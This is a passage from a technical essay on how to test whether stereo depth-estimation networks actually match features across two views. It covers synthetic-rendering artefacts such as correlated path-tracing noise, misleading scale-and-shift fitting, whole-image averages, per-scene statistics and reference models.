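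Repeating this at every layer would show where disparity information passes from the right image's tokens to the left image's. Replacing the right image's tokens before the first global layer should have the full effect, because it is equivalent to swapping the right image. Replacing them in the last layers should have almost no effect, because the left image's tokens should already contain the information. If the effect decreased mainly between layers 10 and 16, the transfer would occur in the same layers as the matching heads.

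The experimenter could then replace only the matching heads' outputs for the left image's panel patches, and compare the effect with that of replacing other heads' outputs in the same layers. Shifting the panel vertically in the right image would again be a useful control.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) applied a similar method to a transformer that sees only one image. It replaced the component of the features that represents depth and measured how much of the effect remained in later layers. After a replacement at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. After a replacement at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. The transformer partly recomputes depth in each layer and overwrites the inserted value. A small effect from replacing the outputs of matching heads in one VGGT layer would therefore not rule out a role for those heads, and the experimenter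 should also replace the outputs of matching heads in several layers at once.

If that still left the ratio at 0.50, the interpretation would depend on the result of swapping the whole right image. If this swap changed the ratio to 0.39, the disparity information must reach the depth map through other heads. If the ratio stayed at 0.50, VGGT would not be using disparity to estimate the panel's depth, however accurately its heads matched the panel's patches.

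## Artefacts and scoring choices that mislead the tests

Many test stimuli are made with renderers or image-editing programs, which can leave artefacts in a pair of images that no pair of photographs has. A network may then match features well in the stimuli but badly in real scenes. Common ways of scoring depth maps can also mislead, because they shrink or spread out the errors that a test was designed to produce.

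### Colours that agree too well

In a simple synthetic pair, a point on a red car has almost the same colour in both images. In photographs, matching pixels agree less closely because two real cameras differ slightly in exposure and reflections change with the viewpoint. A network trained only on synthetic pairs can find matches by equal colour. This is cross-view matching, and the network would respond correctly if an experimenter moved one object in a rendered scene. But it could still fail on photographs, and someone who saw only that failure might wrongly conclude that it relied on monocular cues.

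*Achieving Domain Robustness in Stereo Matching Networks by Removing Shortcut Learning* (Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2021) identified this shortcut and a related one. Synthetic objects often have simplified textures, such as car doors without reflections, so a network can rely on local features that real objects lack. The researchers tried to remove both by altering the training images. They changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the left and right images by different random amounts. They also recoloured two to four patches in one image, each 50 to 100 pixels across, and added grain to them.

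Two cost-volume networks, PSMNet and GwcNet, were trained only on synthetic images and tested on real ones. The table gives the percentage of pixels with errors above 3 pixels on KITTI 2015 and above 2 pixels on Middlebury at half resolution.

| Change to training images | PSMNet, KITTI | PSMNet, Middlebury | GwcNet, KITTI | GwcNet, Middlebury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 33.9 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
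| Patches | 8.1 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 16.4 |
| Colours | 4.5 | 12.3 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Both | 4.0 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 9.1 |

The colour changes alone produced most of the improvement, which suggests that the original networks did compare the two images but used features that were unreliable in photographs. The effect of the patches is harder to interpret. Chuah and colleagues expect them to encourage the use of monocular cues, because a network can still infer depth from the undamaged view when a patch spoils the match. Lower error on real images therefore does not prove that matching has improved.

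Altering the colours at test time is a more direct check. In *ITSA*, Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2022) tested networks trained on SceneFlow on SceneFlow test pairs with altered colours but unchanged disparities. The table gives the mean error in pixels.

| Test pair | PSMNet | GwcNet | CFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.38 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Colours changed differently in each image | 13.98 | 3.13 | 1.34 |
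| Left image grey | 37.68 | 8.41 | 1.32 |
| Right image grey | 9.82 | 2.25 | 1.09 |

CFNet's training included pairs in which the two images had different colour changes, which probably explains why it was so much more stable. The other two networks weren't trained on such pairs, so part of their drop in performance may have nothing to do with matching.

PSMNet's error was almost four times as large when only the left image was made grey as when only the right one was, although either change breaks the colour agreement between the views. The disparity map describes the left image, so PSMNet may also have been using that image's colours as a monocular cue. Making both images grey would help to test this, because brightness would still agree across the views.

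Chuah and colleagues then trained networks to avoid such shortcuts without specifying them in advance. Their method finds the small change to each image that most alters the network's features, applies it, and penalises the difference between the features before and after. With this training, PSMNet's error on KITTI 2015 fell from 29.3% to 5.8%.

These results describe older training methods. *WAFT-Stereo* (2026) presents a network trained on about 7.7 million synthetic pairs. On real scenes from ETH3D, its share of unoccluded pixels with errors above 1 pixel was 81% lower than FoundationStereo's. Its features evidently work on photographs, but at least one version builds on Depth Anything 2, so some of its accuracy may come from single-image knowledge.

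Test stimuli can still allow the colour shortcut, because both images of a random-dot stereogram contain exact copies of the same dots. The same is true when the right image is made by shifting the pixels of a photograph. An experimenter can test whether a model depends on exact copies by making one image 20% darker and adding separate noise to each. A model that passes only on the original pair can match identical pixels but may not be able to match two separately taken photographs.

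### Rendering noise that corresponds across views

A subtler artefact comes from path tracing, a rendering method that estimates each pixel's brightness by averaging over random light paths. With a limited number of paths, some grain remains. Renderers normally use separate random numbers for the two cameras, so the grain seems useless for matching.

At the edge of a soft shadow, some paths from a point reach the lamp and others are blocked, so the point's brightness might vary by 10 grey levels from one render to the next. A fully lit point nearby might vary by only 1. Whether the shadow point is too bright or too dark in the left image doesn't predict which it will be in the right, but the error is likely to be large in both. A band of strong grain therefore follows the shadow's edge in each image and shifts with disparity like a painted line.

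Lin (2026), in *Independent Samples, Correlated Variance*, measured this effect by rendering 20 indoor scenes 30 times per camera. The variance at a pixel is

σ² = (1/N) Σ_n (I_n − Ī)²,

where I_n is the pixel's brightness in render n, Ī is its average and N is 30. Repeating this at every pixel gives a map of how grainy each part of the image is. After Lin used the true disparities to line up the left and right maps, their correlation was 0.754. Without this alignment it was 0.360.

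The noise values had a correlation of −0.0004 at matching points, so the random numbers were independent. The absolute deviations had a correlation of 0.38. On five of the scenes, a second renderer gave correlations of 0.743 with alignment and 0.159 without, so the effect isn't specific to one renderer.

The explanation is that the light leaving a surface point P in direction ω has two parts,

f(P, ω) = f_ind(P) + f_dep(P, ω).

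The part f_ind, which includes soft shadows and light bounced from other surfaces, is the same for both cameras, while f_dep, which includes reflection and refraction, depends on the viewing direction. Where f_ind dominates, brightness is equally hard to estimate for both cameras, so their variance is similar. As this account predicts, glass was about seven times as noisy as other materials, but its variance maps agreed much less (a correlation of 0.301, compared with 0.779).

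The cameras were only 26 mm apart, so they saw each surface from nearly the same direction. The agreement might be weaker for more widely separated views.

### The two-choice test

To find out whether a network could use this correlation, Lin trained a small one on 14 of the scenes and tested it on the other six. The network received a 13 × 13 patch of the left variance map and had to choose between the matching patch of the right map and a decoy 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels to the side. It never saw the images. It scored 78.8% in both training runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

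Lin then shuffled blocks of the right camera's noise, which kept the amount of noise the same but destroyed its alignment with the left camera's noise. Accuracy fell to 50.2% and 49.8%. A further control changed which left and right renders formed a pair. This should make no difference because the variance maps stay the same. As expected, a classifier trained to distinguish the re-paired data from the original performed at chance.

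Thirty renders of each view are far more than a network normally receives. When the network had to rely on the noise in a single render of each view, only one of six training runs learned anything, and that run reached just 54.8%. A network seven times as large did no better.

The most realistic experiment used complete images from single renders, with their ordinary texture. Shuffling the noise lowered the accuracy of normally trained networks by 2.98 and 3.61 percentage points in two runs. Networks trained on shuffled noise lost 0.88 and 0.91 points, so the average loss attributable to the noise cue was 2.40 points. This loss was positive in all six test scenes, which would happen by chance with probability 1/64 (about 0.016).

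The cue therefore has a small effect when ordinary texture is available, at least on this purpose-built network. Lin did not test a full stereo network or claim that the cue harms accuracy on photographs. SceneFlow was rendered without path tracing, so a network trained only on SceneFlow could not have learned the cue.

The finding affects how we interpret several of the tests when a model has trained on path-traced images. A rendered white wall may contain usable matches even where it has no visible markings. When a renderer moves a cushion, the grain pattern moves with it, so the model's response might partly depend on grain. Photographs and random dots drawn directly by a program avoid this problem. Camera noise also varies across an image, but Lin argues that its variance depends on brightness and so adds no information beyond the brightness itself.

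Experimenters can check rendered stimuli with the same shuffle. They average many renders to get a clean image, subtract it from one render to isolate the noise, shuffle the noise in blocks, and add it back to the clean image. If the model's response to the moved cushion stays the same, it didn't depend on aligned noise.

Using more light paths is a weaker remedy. It makes the grain fainter, but increasing their number up to sixteenfold barely changed the correlation. Using the same random numbers for both cameras is worse, because it produced a correlation of 0.45 between pixels at the same coordinates, which could suggest a false match at zero disparity.

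Denoising removes the remaining grain, but dataset builders don't always want that. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?*, Lin, Yan, Raistrick and Deng (2025) found that training with rendering noise improved results on KITTI and worsened them on cleaner benchmarks.

### Fitting predictions to the ground truth

Many depth models have no fixed unit, so experimenters usually fit the prediction to the true depth before scoring it. *OpenDepth* (2026) gives the usual formula, which chooses a scale a and an offset b to minimise

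Σ_i (a·p_i + b − 1/d_i)²,

where p_i is the model's raw output at pixel i and d_i is the true depth. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, fits a scale and an offset for every model it compares, including VGGT, Depth Anything 3 and models that predict depth in metres.

Fitting can conceal a large error. On the pictures and screens photographed by Yao and colleagues, it reduced the mean error of the metric version of Depth Anything 2 from 16.24 to 5.23 pixels and raised the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth from 48.8% to 93.7%.

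Fitting a scale a and a shift b before scoring can hide large errors. Suppose a wall with a flat print of a hole fills the image, and the true disparity is 50 pixels everywhere. Setting a = 0 and b = 50 then gives any prediction a perfect score, even one with a deep hole in the middle. Experimenters can detect this problem by scoring a constant depth map with the same program. If the constant map does well, the score is useless for that scene.

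In a more varied scene, the fit spreads the error around. Suppose the bare wall fills half the image, the print fills a quarter, and a distant corridor fills the rest. A model that relies entirely on appearance inside the print gives these disparities, in pixels:

| Region | True disparity | Prediction | Prediction after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 50 | 50 | 53.2 |
| Print | 50 | 25 | 32.9 |
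| Corridor | 10 | 10 | 20.7 |

The error on the print shrinks from 25 pixels to 17, but the corridor, which the model had right, is now off by almost 11 pixels. The ratio of print disparity to wall disparity rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The earlier formula then gives a cue weight on matching of 0.24, although the model's true weight is zero.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *BenchDepth*, found a similar problem in a simulation. They copied a true depth map, added errors to one corner, then shrank the damaged area while making its errors larger. Without fitting, the share of accurate pixels rose as the area shrank, as it should. Fitting changed the trend entirely, because a few large errors distorted the fit for the whole image. Discarding outliers helped but didn't solve the problem.

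Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, measured how sensitive different scores are to particular errors. They distorted the true depth maps of 95 synthetic scenes, sometimes by moving one object relative to its background and sometimes by simulating a wrong focal length. When these distortions raised the unfitted error equally, the wrong focal length raised the fitted error about 18 times as much as the moved object did. The fitted error is thus relatively insensitive to an object at the wrong depth relative to its background, which is the error most tests of matching look for.

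The experimenter can avoid much of this by fitting only to pixels outside the region under test. In the example, fitting to the wall and corridor gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the print keeps its full error of 25 pixels. Fitting a scale without an offset is also safer where the model's output allows it, because scaling alone preserves the ratio between two disparities.

The fitted scale is worth reporting. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,085 cases in which a single-image model got the depth of most of an image badly wrong. In 78.8% of them, the shape was largely correct and only the overall scale was wrong. A stereo network with a known baseline can recover scale from matching, so a score computed after fitting the scale hides one of the main advantages of a second view.

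### Whole-image averages and region masks

Even without fitting, an average over the whole image can hide a local failure. Suppose a picture on a wall covers 5% of an image. A model that is wrong by 25 pixels inside the picture and by 1 pixel elsewhere has a mean error of

0.05 × 25 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.2 pixels.

A model that is wrong by 2.2 pixels everywhere gets the same score, although it may have matched the picture correctly. This matters in practice. In Yao and colleagues' results on Booster, RAFT-Stereo's error exceeded 3 pixels on 14.9% of all pixels but on 59.4% of those in transparent regions.

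The choice of average can reverse a ranking, as it did in the transparent regions. Across all of Booster, Depth Anything 2 also had a lower mean error than RAFT-Stereo (3.16 pixels compared with 4.08), but it had errors above 3 pixels on more than twice as many pixels.

A region mask marking the pixels in the region under test avoids the dilution. The experimenter should draw it from the known layout of the scene before looking at any predictions, and leave out a few pixels along the border, where a slightly blurred depth edge could dominate the score. The experimenter can then report the errors inside and outside the mask separately, with their direction. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) uses masks to score either a chosen object or the whole scene without its background.

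Averages across images can also hide failures on individual images. Jiang and colleagues report that MoGe-3, a single-image model, predicts depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for an average of 92.6% of pixels on KITTI and 92.7% on ETH3D. Yet it gets most of the image wrong in 0.3% of KITTI images and 5.5% of ETH3D images. Reporting the score for each image would reveal this difference.

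### Comparing each scene with itself

Scenes differ so much in difficulty that they can obscure the effect of an intervention. Suppose an experimenter moves a cushion in six rendered rooms, raising its true disparity from 50 to 55 pixels in each. The model's estimates are:

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 44 | 47 | 50 | 52 | 55 | 58 |
| After | 48 | 52 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 62 |
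| Change | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The average rises by 4.5 pixels. If we treat the two rows of estimates as unrelated samples, the standard error of that rise is about 3 pixels, so the rise could easily be chance. Computing the change within each room first reduces the standard error to about 0.2 pixels, and the model has clearly responded with about 90% of the correct change.

Statistical confidence depends on the number of scenes, not the number of pixels or images. HAMMER, one of the datasets that Jiang and colleagues used, has 775 images but only seven scenes. Jiang and colleagues therefore resampled whole scenes when a dataset had few of them. For their best model, this gave an average failure rate of 7.7%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 11.3%. Treating similar images as independent would have made the interval misleadingly narrow.

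In a sign test, if an intervention has no real effect, the chance that all n scenes change in the predicted direction is 1/2ⁿ, which is 1/16 for four scenes and 1/32 for five. The five rendered objects in the attention knockout experiment are therefore just enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, provided the error rose for all five.

### Two reference models

Running a classical matcher and a single-image model on the same stimuli shows whether a test works as intended. On random dots, the matcher should find the hidden square, and a network trained on one view should do no better than guessing. If that network succeeds, the image contains a clue to the square, such as an unfilled strip. On the print of a hole, the matcher should find a flat wall and the single-image model should find a hole. If both find a flat wall, the cues don't conflict.

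The matcher also helps to explain failures. In the 2021 comparison by Chuah and colleagues, semi-global matching, a classical program that compares pixels and favours smooth surfaces, had large errors on 7.6% of KITTI 2015 pixels. After ordinary training on SceneFlow, PSMNet had large errors on 30.7%, so the photographs contained usable matches that it had missed. With the altered training images, PSMNet's error fell to 4.3%, lower than the classical program's.

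Both reference models need the same conditions as the model under test. If VGGT receives shrunken images, the matcher should too. The fitting also has to be the same, because it can change which model scores better. On the illusions photographed by Yao and colleagues, VGGT's mean error of 6.16 pixels is lower than DepthPro's 12.26 before fitting but higher than the 4.36 DepthPro achieved after fitting.
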